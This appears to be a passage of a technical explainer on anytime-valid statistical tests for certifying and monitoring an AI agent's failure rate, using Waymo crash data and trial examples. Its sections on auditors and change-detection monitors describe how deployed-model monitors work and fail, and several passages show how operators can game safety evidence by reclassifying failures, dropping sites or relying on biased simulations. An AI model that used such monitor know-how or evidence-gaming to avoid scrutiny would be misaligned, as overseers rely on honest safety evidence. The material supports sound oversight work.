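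*ALL-IN meta-analysis for flexibility and validity in prospective and retrospective evidence synthesis* (Ter Schure, Amstutz and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to seven trials testing whether the BCG tuberculosis vaccine protected healthcare workers against COVID-19. Five of the trials stopped recruiting early, and nobody can be certain whether disappointing results influenced those decisions. The anytime-valid interval is valid either way. It extends about three standard errors on each side of the estimate instead of the usual two, and the extra width is unnecessary when results did not influence which data were collected. The paper's example is five mpox trials that began independently of one another's results.

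### Adaptation that does

The protection ends when someone decides what to count after seeing the outcome. Suppose the company finds a reason to reclassify the agent's first serious failure as minor. With the bet on 1 in 50,000, an agent exactly at its limit would then have about a 16% chance of passing, compared with 5% if the failure still counted.

Dropping bad sites from the record is even more damaging. Imagine that ten sites each run a borderline agent for 10,000 tasks, and the company leaves out every site that had a failure. The remaining record will have no failures. There is a 53% chance that at least four sites remain, and 40,000 tasks without a failure are enough to pass. Closing a bad site is harmless as long as its past tasks stay in the record.

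A company can legitimately steer hard tasks away from the agent if it limits its claim to the tasks the agent still handles. Suppose a tenth of requests are complicated, and the agent fails on 8 in 10,000 of those and 0.3 in 10,000 of the rest. Its overall failure rate is then 1.07 in 10,000, slightly above its limit. If staff take over the complicated requests, the agent will pass after about 94,000 tasks on average, and the result will be true of the simple requests it handled. The result becomes misleading if the company advertises it for all requests or later returns the complicated ones to the agent.

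### Users, attackers and clusters of failures

Users change their behaviour in response to the agent. Customers who find that it handles simple requests well may start bringing it harder ones, which can raise the failure rate. Attackers deliberately look for weaknesses. The running-average result covers both cases, because p_i can depend on anything that happened earlier. Choe and Ramdas also allow this dependence in their proofs, which hold even if an opponent sets the probability of each outcome after seeing the forecasts.

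But the guarantee offers little protection against an attacker who arrives late. After 500,000 tasks with 5 failures, an attacker with a reliable trick could cause 17 serious failures in quick succession without bringing the evidence below 20.

Clustered failures cause a different problem. Suppose a bad note enters the agent's memory once in 50,000 tasks, and each bad note causes 20 serious failures in a row before staff remove it. Over the long run, the agent fails about four times in 10,000 tasks. Yet it has a 47% chance of passing the test by completing its first 37,400 tasks without a failure. The conclusion would be correct, because p_i was 1 in 50,000 on each of those tasks, but it would not indicate how many failures the next bad note will cause. A valid test is therefore consistent with Salako and Zhao's warning that clustering undermines a clean record.

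### Auditors who search for failures

Field data show how an agent performs on the tasks customers bring. An auditor can learn more from each check by looking for weak spots and choosing the next case based on the last result. The average result then can't be used to estimate ordinary performance, because the auditor favors hard cases. In *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) ask what such an audit can establish.

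They define a failure mode as a group of inputs that is common enough to matter, at least 5% of the total in their experiments, and on which the system scores below a target. They then test two hypotheses:

- The model's hypothesis is that no failure mode exists.
- The auditor's hypothesis is that, within a budget of m cases, the auditor will have settled on failing groups and will sample only those from then on.

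Rejecting the model's hypothesis reveals a failure mode, while rejecting the auditor's means that the system has passed this particular audit. Both tests work by betting. Suppose the target is 85% accuracy and the auditor bets that a group's accuracy is 50%. Each wrong answer multiplies the auditor's capital by 3.3 and each right answer multiplies it by 0.59, so three wrong answers in a row are enough to push it past 20.

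Passing a system takes longer. Zhou and colleagues proved that before case m, no anytime-valid test of the auditor's hypothesis can have more power than its permitted error rate, because the auditor might still find a failing group. The two hypotheses cannot both be true, so running both tests at the 5% level keeps the overall error rate at 5%. Both can be false if a failure mode exists and the auditor misses it. They become exact opposites only as the budget grows without limit and the auditor is certain to converge on a failure mode if one exists.

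The first experiment used 448 graduate-level science questions with simulated answers. Accuracy in chemistry ranged from 25–40% in the worst version to 92–96% in a version with no failure mode, and the target was 85%. Each audit could check up to 250 answers, and the researchers ran 100 audits per setting. An auditor who knew where the weakness was could prove it with 15 to 25 answers. For auditors who had to find the weakness, the most successful method adjusted its bets during the audit and divided them among different possible starting points, since the search might take some time.

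Auditors who followed a fixed sampling plan often missed the failure mode and passed the system. Zhou and colleagues point out that these passes are mathematically correct but easy to misread as evidence of general reliability. When no failure mode existed, every method usually passed the system, though the better auditors needed more answers.

The second experiment audited a real language-model system that extracts social information, such as housing problems, from clinical notes. Human reviewers had checked 81 notes in 28 categories, giving 2,268 comparisons. The system agreed with them 88% of the time overall, but agreement ranged from 58% to 100% across categories, and 11 categories fell below the 83% target. The auditor started without accuracy figures for any category but came to sample the weak ones more often (the correlation between a category's accuracy and how often it was sampled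 was −0.84). The same adaptive method again had the most power among those that were not given the weak categories in advance. A third experiment, with bird photographs and simulated accuracy, showed similar trends.

Because the auditor's bets and targets change, either verdict shows only that something was true at some time. That is enough to prove a weakness, since one failing group refutes the claim that there are none. It is much weaker support for a pass, which shows only that the auditor sampled at least one adequate group after the budget ran out.

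The small samples are also enough only when failures are common. Even if the AI company's auditor immediately tested a group of requests with ten times the permitted rate of serious failures, and bet on exactly that rate, the auditor would need to check about 2,750 tasks on average to prove the weakness.

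## Detecting that a claim has stopped being true

The alarm test uses the same kind of game as the supporting test, with the bet reversed. The hypothesis is now that the chance of a serious failure is at most 1 in 10,000 on every task, and the gambler bets on a higher rate, say five times the limit. Each serious failure multiplies the evidence by 5, and each task without one multiplies it by 0.9996. If the true rate is below the limit, failures are too rare to offset the evidence lost on the other tasks, so one game again covers every rate the hypothesis allows.

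If the operator starts this test on day 1 and raises the alarm when the evidence reaches 20, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%. Three failures in the first 4,500 tasks would trigger the alarm, as would five in the first 12,600. On day 30 it takes ten failures, compared with seven for an ordinary test run only once.

The test is slow to detect a change that comes after a long run of good performance. If the test starts when the agent gets worse, five failures in 10,000 tasks bring the evidence to about 57. If it also includes the 500,000 good tasks and five failures from the earlier example, the evidence is only about 2 × 10^-82. The alarm would then take roughly another 470,000 tasks to go off if the agent kept failing at five times its limit, and by that time customers would have suffered about 240 serious failures.

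### Restarting the test at every step

The remedy is to start a new game with a fresh $1 before every task and keep all the games running. A game that begins around the time of the change carries no losses from the good years. There are two standard ways to combine the games, and each requires the operator to store only one number:

- The Shiryaev–Roberts method adds up the capital of all the games. After each task, the new total is the multiplier × (old total + 1).
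- CUSUM, short for "cumulative sum", keeps only the richest game. The new value is the multiplier × the old value or 1, whichever is larger.

Page published CUSUM in 1954, and Shiryaev and Roberts described their method in the 1960s (Ramdas, 2026, *Universality of e-detectors for ARL control*). *E-detectors* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2022) extended both methods to any hypothesis that has an e-process. An e-detector is a running measure whose expected value, whenever monitoring stops, is at most the expected number of tasks monitored by then.

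This changes what the operator can promise about false alarms. Each task adds another $1 to the Shiryaev–Roberts total, and the bets are fair at best while the agent stays within its limit. The expected total when the alarm sounds therefore cannot exceed the expected number of tasks completed by then. Since the total must reach the threshold to trigger the alarm, a threshold of 1,000,000 means that such an agent will complete at least a million tasks on average before a false alarm. A false alarm will almost certainly come eventually, whereas the original test had a 95% chance of never raising one.

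An operator can keep the lifetime promise by giving later games smaller shares of a single dollar, but Shin and colleagues point out that the delay in detecting a change then grows with the age of the service. Suppose the game that starts on day k gets 1/(k(k + 1)) of the dollar, so the shares never add up to more than $1. If the agent's failure rate rises to five times its limit, the game that starts that day needs about 9,000 tasks to turn its share into $20 when the rise comes on day 1, and about 38,000 when it comes on day 501.

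An alarm rule can also have a low average rate of false alarms but a high chance of an early one. A rule that sounds on the first task half the time, and otherwise waits two million tasks, averages one false alarm per million tasks. Ramdas shows that e-detectors exclude such rules, because the chance of a false alarm within the first t tasks is at most t divided by the threshold. For the AI service, that limit is 3% for the first 30,000 tasks. Ramdas also proved the converse, that any alarm rule satisfying this kind of bound at every stopping time, including those chosen while watching the data, is equivalent to thresholding some e-detector.

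The guarantee doesn't require a constant failure rate. Shin and colleagues illustrate this with the Cleveland Cavaliers, a basketball team whose chance of winning varies from game to game. They set a threshold of 1,000 games, more than ten regular seasons, and used the margin of victory or defeat in each game. The method detected an improvement during the 2014–15 season, after LeBron James had rejoined the team.

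However, the hypothesis requires the rate to stay at or below the limit throughout. If the AI agent exceeds its limit every weekday but stays within it on average because weekends are quiet, the alarm may well sound. That would be a false alarm only if the company's claim covers the average rather than each day.

### How long detection takes

At five times the limit, the logarithm of the evidence grows by about 0.000405 per task. With a new game for every task and one false alarm per million tasks, the usual estimate of the delay is

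ln(1,000,000) ÷ 0.000405 ≈ 34,000 tasks

That is 34 days for the AI service, with about 17 serious failures along the way.

The operator could instead start a new game each morning and allow one false alarm per 1,000 days. Ramdas covers this case with a "clock", which lets the allowance for false alarms grow with days, tasks or any other measure of exposure. The threshold falls to 1,000. The estimated delay, counted from the first game started after the change, falls to about 17,000 tasks, with eight or nine failures. If the service grew to 10,000 tasks a day, that would take less than two days.

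Daily restarts seem to halve the delay because the 34,000 figure counts only the game that began exactly at the change. The false alarm rate is the same either way, since at 1,000 tasks a day, one per million tasks equals one per 1,000 days. But thousands of slightly older games also hold capital. During a long stretch without failures, the Shiryaev–Roberts total settles at about 2,500, so it has to grow only 400-fold to reach a million, which takes about 15,000 tasks. If failures then came exactly every 2,000 tasks, the sixth would set off the alarm. CUSUM gains less from the older games because it keeps only the one with the most capital, and Shin and colleagues warn that using the same threshold for it can be very conservative.

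The size of the change matters far more than the method. With daily restarts, one false alarm per 1,000 days and a bet on the correct new rate, the estimates are:

| New failure rate | Tasks before detection | Serious failures by then |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times the limit | 179,000 | 36 |
| 5 times the limit | 17,000 | 8 or 9 |
| 20 times the limit | 1,700 | 3 or 4 |

If the agent's failure rate only doubled, the company would probably take about six months to find out. The bet on five times the limit would suit that case poorly, because it tends to gain only when the true rate is above about 2.5 times the limit. A mixture that divides each new dollar equally between the three bets in the table helps here too, but it needs about 2,700 extra tasks when the true rate is five times the limit.

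### Harmful and harmless changes

The AI company's alarm does not respond to new kinds of customer unless serious failures become more frequent. Many machine-learning monitors respond to any change in the data, even a harmless one. Podkopaev and Ramdas argued that an alarm should sound only when a model's errors rise by more than a stated tolerance.

Their test first uses labelled data from before release to find an upper bound on the model's normal error rate. It then calculates a lower confidence bound on the average error rate in service and raises an alarm when this exceeds the first bound plus the tolerance. They tried it on a network that reads handwritten digits, with a tolerance of 10 percentage points. Of the distortions they tested, only shifting the digits within the image consistently and seriously reduced its accuracy, although this distortion looks the mildest to a person. In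 an experiment with photographs, only the thickest of three levels of fog consistently set off the alarm.

*Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications* applies the same idea to systems that estimate their own uncertainty, such as a robot estimating its position. Near a cliff, a robot that underestimates its uncertainty may drive over the edge, whereas overestimating it keeps the robot further away than necessary. The proposed tests therefore reject only overconfidence. They also allow a small tolerance, because with enough data an exact test will reject even a trivial mismatch. For the robot, the paper uses an e-value monitor that runs during operation.

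### Alarms that do not need the right answers

Podkopaev and Ramdas's test needs true labels, though they can arrive late. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) replaces the labels with a second model's predictions of the first model's errors. These predictions explained only about 10% to 26% of the variation in the errors, but the method only needs them to separate large errors from small ones. It measures how often the predicted error exceeds a threshold and subtracts the share of false flags found in labelled data.

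Across four datasets with artificial changes, the threshold method detected 83% of harmful changes, and 11% of its alarms were false. Averaging the predicted errors instead detected 67%, with 41% of alarms false. When models trained on US census data from one state in 2014 were tested on other states and years, the threshold method detected only 48% of harmful changes, though just 2% of its alarms were false.

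The guarantee assumes that false flags are no more common in service than in the labelled data. This is a reasonable approximation when errors are common, but a serious problem for the AI agent because its failure limit is so low. If the second model wrongly flagged 1% of sound tasks before release and 1.05% afterwards, the extra flags would look like 5 more failures per 10,000 tasks, five times the company's limit.

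Some models also keep adjusting to new inputs after deployment, without labels. This can help for a while, but it can also make accuracy fall to almost zero without any warning. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation*, use the model's uncertainty as the warning signal. After each adjustment, they reset the uncertainty threshold using the original labelled data. The model's confidence need not be accurate, as long as it separates right answers from wrong ones well enough to keep false flags under control. The method could miss a model that still works on the old data but has become confidently wrong on the new data.

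### Conformal test martingales

Another family of monitors tests whether the data have stopped being exchangeable, meaning that their order has started to carry information. A conformal test martingale scores how strange each new observation looks, then ranks that score among the earlier ones. If the data are exchangeable, every rank is equally likely. The gambler bets that some ranks will be more common than others, and makes money if new observations keep looking unusually strange or unusually ordinary.

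The basic version also reacts to harmless changes. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a hospital model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. An influx of young adults, a group the model already handles well, should not set off an alarm, but a shift to much older patients or a new microbe that is especially dangerous to children should.

WATCH reweights earlier scores to allow for mild changes in the inputs, and runs a second martingale based on the inputs alone. If both martingales detect a change, the inputs have probably changed too much for the reweighting to correct. If only the main martingale does, the relationship between inputs and right answers has probably changed, as with the new microbe. The main martingale's scores can't be calculated without the right answers.

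In tests on three datasets, with a 1% chance of ever raising a false alarm, WATCH detected harmful changes after an average of 116 to 190 observations, compared with 537 to 803 for Podkopaev and Ramdas's method. Restarting removed most of WATCH's advantage. When both methods used restarts and allowed one false alarm per 20,000 observations, the averages were 102 to 156 for WATCH and 111 to 193 for the other method.

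The first four versions of WATCH omitted a condition that its theorem needs, and Prinster and colleagues later published a counterexample with three observations. Under the corrected theorem, each observation may depend on which values came before it, but not on their order. The paper's experiments meet this condition, but data from an AI agent that keeps notes between tasks might not.

### Stopping an agent in the middle of a task

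A monitor can also look for signs of failure within a single task. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) uses a verifier, a model that scores an agent's progress after each step. The method tests the hypothesis that the run will succeed, and measures the evidence against it by how much more probable the scores are in failed runs than in successful ones. It estimates these probabilities from a few hundred earlier runs.

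Ville's inequality does not hold exactly for evidence built from estimates. On two of the three datasets in E-valuator's main comparison, a threshold based on it stopped more successful runs than permitted. E-valuator instead takes a separate set of past successful runs, records the highest evidence each one reached, and sets a threshold that few of them exceeded. In a question-answering test with a permitted false-alarm rate of 40%, E-valuator caught 78% of failing runs and wrongly stopped 31% of successful ones. Using the verifier's scores directly caught 84% of failing runs but wrongly stopped 60% of successful ones.

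These false-alarm rates apply to each run, so false alarms add up in a busy service. At 5%, the AI company would interrupt about 50 sound tasks a day. Cutting that to one a day would require a rate of 0.1%, and with the paper's settings E-valuator would need at least 10,200 successful runs to set the threshold. Those runs would also have to resemble current ones, so a change in the service could invalidate the monitor.

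### An alarm that would not stop

*When the Martingale Never Stops Firing* (Han and Qu, 2026) tested what happens when a monitor with a mathematical guarantee controls a real system. Han and Qu added a filter to three large forecasting models to correct each model's forecasts as new data arrived. A conformal test martingale tracked the size of the filter's errors. When the evidence reached 20, the system partly reset the filter and made it adapt faster, on the assumption that conditions had changed.

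The researchers fixed the design before running it on five real datasets, including weather, traffic and electricity use. On each dataset, they ran three versions of the system with three forecasting models and three random seeds, for a total of 135 runs. If the guarantee had applied, at most about 7 runs should have raised any alarm. All 135 runs did, with between 18 and 1,340 alarms each.

Nobody had corrupted these data, but real data can change, so this result alone does not prove that the alarms were false. Two further experiments provide much stronger evidence that they were. When Han and Qu fed the same monitoring code independent random scores, it raised an alarm in at most 1 of 60 runs under each condition, so the code itself was working properly. They then ran the complete system, including the filter, on artificial data with no change in them. All 60 runs raised alarms, the first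 within 67 steps.

The filter's errors had evidently come to depend on one another, both because of its adjustments and because the test supplied overlapping data. Each forecast covered 96 steps, and consecutive targets shared 95 of them. The experiment doesn't show how much each cause contributed. Replacing the monitor with e-detectors didn't help, because they also raised alarms in all 135 runs. At a threshold of 10,000, the Shiryaev–Roberts version typically raised 320 alarms per run, when no more than about 5 were expected.

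The response to the alarms made the errors larger. During one disturbance in the weather data, the monitor raised an alarm every 5 to 10 steps, so the filter never settled. With one forecasting model, the squared error at the worst moment was 12 times what it was without the monitor. With the other two, the errors grew so large that all six runs had to stop. In further tests, the worst damage came from combining the partial reset with giving the filter each complete answer immediately. When answers arrived 96 steps late, no run had to stop, but the monitored system still had larger errors than the unmonitored one.

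The monitored system was also worse at its intended job of adapting to real changes. On artificial data, it adapted more slowly than the plain filter in all three trials, and its final error was about four times as large. The useful part of the design was a simple rule that limited the influence of extreme errors. On one dataset, isolated bad readings more than quadrupled the plain filter's error, but with this rule they raised the error by only 15%. A fixed cutoff with no martingale protected against such readings even better.

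This is one design, and it monitored forecast errors, not serious failures. The AI company's alarm test assumes that, given everything that has happened so far, the next task's chance of failure is at or below the limit. This assumption is weaker than exchangeability, but feedback can break it too. Suppose one bad note per million tasks enters the agent's memory and causes 20 serious failures in a row. The long-run failure rate would be only a fifth of the limit, but an alarm that restarts at every task and has a threshold of a million would go off at the fourth failure.

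### Checks to run before trusting an alarm

Han and Qu recommend that anyone who claims a guarantee for a monitor should publish the number of alarms on clean data, a test of the deployed code on data that satisfy the assumptions, and a check for dependence. The AI company could begin by simulating 1,000 records of 30,000 tasks each, with independent failures at exactly the limit. If the monitor is set to one false alarm per million tasks, the company should expect alarms in no more than about 30 of the records. Many more would suggest a mistake in the code or the threshold.

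Han and Qu's monitor passed a test of this kind, so the company also has to run the whole service, including the agent's memory and any automatic response, on a test workload that does not change. Serious failures would be too rare in this test to be useful, but the company can run the same alarm on minor failures with a higher limit. It should then make the agent worse on purpose and measure how long the alarm takes to go off. Replaying old service records also helps, as long as someone investigates each alarm, since some may reveal real problems that nobody noticed.

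The last check is on the response to an alarm. Han and Qu conclude that existing methods do not limit the harm done by responding to a wrong alarm. The company could run the alarm for a few months without letting it trigger any response, and work out how much harm each response would have done. Having staff approve refunds for a day does little harm if the alarm is false, whereas automatically erasing the agent's memory or switching to an older version could cause new failures, which could then set off the next alarm. The company should choose the response and write it into the safety case before the alarm goes live.

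## Combining evidence from several sites, versions and sources

Each test so far has used a single record. An operator may have many records, from different sites, older versions, laboratory tests and simulations. The right way to combine them depends on the claim.

Waymo's driverless taxis are a useful example because Waymo publishes mileage and crash rates for each city. By the end of June 2026, the taxis had covered 271.3 million miles with no human driver. They had about 3 crashes that killed or seriously injured someone, while human drivers would have had about 58 over the same distance in the same areas.

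An assessor can turn this comparison into a betting test for each city. The hypothesis is that Waymo's rate is at least as high as the human rate, and the bet is that it is half as high. If the taxis have N crashes where human drivers would have M, the earlier formula for miles gives evidence of

0.5^N × exp(M/2)

| City | Miles (millions) | Crashes expected of human drivers | Waymo crashes | Evidence |
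|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco Bay Area | 82.4 | 32.1 | 2 | 2.4 million |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 10.1 | 0 | 153 |
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 9.2 | 1 | 50 |
| Austin | 21.1 | 3.6 | 0 | 6.0 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 1.9 | 0 | 2.6 |

Waymo gives a percentage difference for each city, and the crash counts in the table are the whole numbers that match those percentages. The expected crashes add up to 57 instead of 58 because Waymo rounds its city rates. Below, a city is "safe" if Waymo's crash rate there is lower than the human rate. Waymo says its safety case, not this comparison, has to establish whether the taxis are safe enough.

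### Some, every, average or which

To show that at least one city is safe, the assessor has to reject the hypothesis that none is. If the records are independent, the assessor can multiply the five results, which gives about 3 × 10^11. Otherwise the assessor can average them, which gives about 480,000. San Francisco's result would be enough on its own. Austin's and Atlanta's results are each below 20, and so are their product (15.5) and their average (4.3), so they don't show that at least one of those two cities is safe.

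Readers can easily credit a large product of betting scores to the wrong member of the group. In *ALL-IN meta-analysis*, ter Schure and Grünwald (2021) calculated betting scores for two COVID-19 vaccine trials against the hypothesis that a vaccine prevents at most 30% of cases. Pfizer's trial had 8 cases in the vaccine group and 162 in the placebo group, for a score of about 118 million. CureVac's had 83 cases in the vaccine group and 145 in the placebo group, for a score of 1.84. The product is over 200 million, but it shows only that at least one of the vaccines prevents more than 30% of cases.

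To show that every city is safe, the assessor should use the smallest of the five e-values. If Atlanta is unsafe, its e-value has an expected value of at most 1, and the smallest e-value cannot exceed it. The same argument works for any other city. This rule needs no independence and no correction for the number of cities, but the result depends entirely on the city with the weakest evidence, which here is Atlanta, with an e-value of 2.6. Atlanta would need about 27 million miles without a serious crash to reach 20, or some 17 more months at its latest quarterly mileage.

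Some claims fall between "some" and "every", such as "at least three cities are safe". *Admissibility in partial conjunction testing* (Wang and Owen, 2015) studies tests of whether at least r out of n hypotheses are false. A standard method ignores the r − 1 strongest results and combines the rest. The paper uses p-values, but the method also suits e-values. For "at least three", the assessor drops San Francisco and Los Angeles and multiplies the e-values of the other three cities to get about 770. For "at least four", only Austin and Atlanta remain, and their product is 15.5. If the cities are independent, the data support three safe cities but not quite four. *Replicability Analysis for Natural Language Processing* (2017) uses the same kind of claim to count the datasets on which one algorithm beats another.

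For a claim about the fleet average, the assessor should pool the counts. Three crashes against an expected 57 give 0.5^3 × exp(28.5), or about 3 × 10^11. Multiplying the cities' separate results gives the same number, because every city uses the same proportional bet and the crash counts therefore add. If the bets differed between cities, the product would support only the weaker claim that at least one city is safe.

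Pooling results can hide poor performance in one city. If Atlanta had had six serious crashes, more than three times the human rate, the pooled evidence would still be above 4 billion. Pooling can also hide weaker performance in one kind of driving. Waymo reports 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers overall, but the reduction is 96% for collisions with other vehicles at intersections and only 48% for front-to-rear collisions.

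Testing whether each city is safe at a threshold of 20 allows a 5% error rate per city, so a company with hundreds of sites could wrongly approve many. Selection methods instead limit the false discovery rate, the expected share of wrong entries on the list of approved sites. Ruodu Wang and Aaditya Ramdas introduced e-BH, a selection method for e-values, in 2022. To keep the false discovery rate at or below 5%, it ranks the n sites by e-value and lists the top k, where k is the largest number for which the kth site has an e-value of at least n/(0.05 × k). With five cities, Phoenix ranks third and has an e-value of 50, above the required 33, but Austin ranks fourth and has 6, below the required 25. The list is San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix.

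*Bringing closure to FDR control* (Xu, Fischer and Ramdas, 2025) gives a rule that lists at least as many sites, and often more, with the same guarantee. It checks the average evidence of every possible group of sites. For a list of four, Austin needs evidence of at least 5 on its own, which it has. But Austin and Atlanta must also average at least 5, and they average 4.3, so Austin stays off the list. If the assessor had left Atlanta out of the analysis from the start, Austin would have made the list with evidence of only 6.

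That is legitimate because the guarantee covers the list as a whole, but it would be poor support for a safety claim about Austin. *Confidence and discoveries with e-values* (Vovk and Wang, 2019) discusses methods that bound the number of wrong entries, which a regulator might find more useful than an average share.

### How far to trust the Waymo calculation

The bet on half the human rate was chosen after the results were known, so Ville's inequality does not strictly apply. The choice of bet matters most where there is little evidence. An analyst who had seen Austin's clean record could bet on a rate of zero, which would raise Austin's evidence from 6 to 36 but reduce San Francisco's to zero.

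The calculation also treats the human rates as exact. If they were 20% lower, San Francisco's evidence would drop to about 96,000 and Phoenix's to just under 20. Waymo does not correct this benchmark for unreported crashes, which probably makes the human rates too low. It does adjust the benchmark for where its taxis drive, but that adjustment is an estimate.

The rates being compared also need to use the same unit. Waymo compares crashed vehicles per mile, because a collision between two human drivers involves two vehicles from the benchmark population. Nationally, there were 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles in 2022, but 1.9 crashes. Comparing Waymo's crashed-vehicle rate with the human crash rate would make the taxis look much worse.

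Waymo recalculates its published 95% intervals roughly every quarter, but they are fixed-sample intervals and do not account for repeated looks at the data. Waymo (2025) lists six releases between September 2024 and September 2025, including one that changed both the human benchmark and how Waymo identified injuries. Accounting for the repeated looks makes little difference for the fleet as a whole. Under the confidence-sequence formula for rare failures, Waymo's rate is at least 83% below the human rate, compared with 87% under an ordinary one-sided bound.

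An outsider could fix the bet before each release to avoid choosing it after the fact. On 24 June 2026, Waymo (2026) published results through March on its dashboard. They showed 47 fewer serious crashes than expected, a 94% reduction, which implies 3 crashes instead of the expected 50. Three months later the total was still 3, so the 50.7 million new miles apparently added none. At the June city rates, human drivers would have had about 11 serious crashes over those miles, and a bet on half their rate would have produced evidence of about 250.

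Subtracting the published totals gives only 8 expected crashes and evidence of 55. The gap suggests that Waymo changed its benchmark between the releases. Late information could lower either figure, because Waymo lists a crash's severity as "unknown" until it obtains the police report. Two late additions would reduce the 55 to below 20.

### When evidence can be multiplied

Vovk and Wang (2019) proved in *E-values* that averaging works no matter how the results depend on one another, because the expected value of an average is always the average of the expected values. They also showed that, without further assumptions, essentially no other rule that treats all the results alike can do better.

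Multiplying e-values from dependent sites can give a product with an expected value above 1. Suppose two sites each have a 5% chance of an e-value of 20 and otherwise get 0, so each e-value has an expected value of 1. If both sites always get 20 together, the product has a 5% chance of being 400 and is otherwise 0, so its expected value is 20.

Independence would prevent this, but a weaker condition is enough. In *Merging sequential e-values via martingales*, Vovk and Wang (2020) require only that each e-value has an expected value of at most 1 given the earlier ones. An operator can therefore use the first site's results to choose the bet for the second. Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez (2026) build a drug-approval scheme this way in *Optimizing Social Utility in Sequential Experiments*. The developer chooses each trial's size after seeing the previous results, and the regulator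 multiplies the e-values and approves the drug if their product passes a threshold.

Records can be combined while they are still being collected. *The Anytime-Valid Logrank Test* (2020) multiplies results from trials in different hospitals, in whatever order the events arrive, with no limit on the number of trials. According to ter Schure and colleagues, researchers could use interim data from COVID-19 trials of the BCG vaccine in South Africa and the Netherlands to conclude by the end of 2020, before any single trial had finished, that the vaccine had no clinically relevant benefit.

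Sites that share software can break the condition by failing together. Suppose the AI company runs its agent at ten sites that all depend on one payment service. Whenever that service returns bad data, every copy of the agent makes a serious error at once. Each copy fails once in 10,000 tasks, which is exactly the limit. After 3,750 clean tasks, each site's evidence is 1.35, and multiplying the evidence from all ten sites gives 20. The chance of ten clean records is 69% because the sites fail together, compared with 2.4% if they failed independently.

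Results from different sites become dependent when an outage, an update or an attacker's trick reaches every site at once. Shared software alone does not make them dependent. Ten copies with the same fixed failure rate, working on unrelated tasks, still give independent results.

If such events are possible, the operator can average the sites' results for each short period and multiply the averages from successive periods. This is valid if, given everything that has happened so far at all the sites, each site's next e-value has an expected value of at most 1. In the example, the periods must be short enough to put each shared failure in a single period. The evidence after 3,750 clean tasks per site is then 1.35 instead of 20, because with averaging, ten clean sites provide evidence no faster than one.

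### Evidence gathered with different information

Averaging can also go wrong if the operator uses one site's record to decide when to stop another site's test. Suppose an update reaches site A on Monday and site B on Tuesday. Site B's evidence stands at 1, and on Tuesday it will either double or fall to 0, with equal probability. This is a fair bet for someone who sees only site B's record, but the operator can tell from site A's record on Monday which will happen. If the operator stops site B's test before a fall and lets it continue before a doubling, the expected result is (1 + 2)/2 = 1.5, so the stopped result is not an e-value.

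In *Combining Evidence Across Filtrations*, Choe and Ramdas demonstrate this with simulated sequences of zeros and ones that had no pattern. They ran a conformal test martingale, which uses only the ranks of the observations, but used the raw data to decide when to stop, stopping at the first five zeros in a row. The martingale's value at stopping averaged 1.39 over 10,000 simulations, whereas a valid e-value would average at most 1.

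Their remedy corrects the maximum, as the half square root described earlier does, but costs less when the evidence is very strong. If the highest evidence so far is M, it counts as

(M − 1 − ln M) ÷ (ln M)²

The operator can then average the corrected figure with other evidence. A peak of 20 counts as only 1.8, a peak of 1,000 as 21 and a peak of a million as about 5,200. Choe and Ramdas proved that a correction of this general kind is necessary if the method has to work for every e-process. A site's own test needs no correction if the operator only wants to know whether its evidence ever reaches 20. In the two-site example, watching site A cannot change the chance that site B's evidence doubles.

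Lists of safe sites have the same weakness. Wang, Dandapanthula and Ramdas (2025), in *Anytime-valid FDR control with the stopped e-BH procedure*, show that e-BH can lose its guarantee when the operator watches all the sites and uses their results to decide when to stop. The problem does not arise if the sites are independent, or if each new set of outcomes at a site depends on the past only through conditions that the operator has recorded and the test takes into account. The AI company should therefore record when each update reaches each site.

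### Successive versions

Multiplying the evidence from each version tests the hypothesis that every version was unsafe. Suppose the AI company's old version completed 60,000 tasks without a serious failure, which gives evidence of about 122. The new version has had one failure in 5,000 tasks, which gives evidence of 0.3. The product is 36, even though the new version has failed at twice the permitted rate.

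With the same bet throughout, this supports the claim that the average failure rate over all 65,000 tasks was below the limit. It does not support a claim about the new version, whose own data give only 0.3. How much the old record can add depends on what changed between the versions.

Waymo also combines data from all its software releases. It says that dividing the miles into smaller portions would reduce statistical power, and that recent driving already makes up a larger share of the total. Combining releases is reasonable for measuring the effect the taxis have had so far. Waymo assesses the safety of each new release separately, before deployment.

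### Adding laboratory tests, simulations and p-values

A laboratory result can be included in the product of e-values only if it is itself an e-value for the claim about real service. Suppose the agent completed 20,000 test tasks before release with no serious failure. If those tasks were a random sample of what customers ask for, they give an e-value of about 5. The agent then needs to complete 17,400 tasks in service without a serious failure, instead of 37,400.

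Test tasks are often easier than real ones. If the company can show that serious failures are at least half as common in the laboratory as in service, it can test the laboratory record against half the limit. If it also halves the betting rate, the evidence drops from 5 to 2.2. Without such a link, the test results would provide no valid evidence about service, because an agent could be perfect in the laboratory and unsafe in service.

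The company should also correct for choosing which version to release. If it tested 20 candidates and released the one with the best laboratory score, it should divide that score by 20 before multiplying.

Some sources report only a p-value. Its reciprocal is not an e-value, because p-values near zero would make the expected value infinite. Vovk and Wang give a family of valid conversions, including

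(1 − p + p × ln p) ÷ (p × (ln p)²)

A p-value of 5% converts to an e-value of 1.8, 1% to 4.5 and 0.1% to 21. Betting directly on the original counts usually gives a larger e-value. For Austin's clean record, an ordinary one-sided test gives a p-value of 2.8%, which converts to 2.4, while the direct bet gives 6.0.

Converting a p-value to an e-value does not correct for someone having checked it daily until it looked good. Some software reports a larger number, the Vovk–Sellke bound, which is 8 for a p-value of 1%. This bound is not an e-value either, because it uses the most favourable conversion, chosen after seeing the p-value.

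### When one source is biased

Simulation can produce enough evidence to outweigh contrary field data. A million simulated tasks without a serious failure would give evidence of about 6 × 10^34. Suppose the simulator leaves out the requests that cause failures, and the real agent fails ten times in 30,000 tasks. The field evidence is then about 10^-6, but multiplying the two still gives more than 10^28. Averaging them gives about 3 × 10^34, which is just as misleading.

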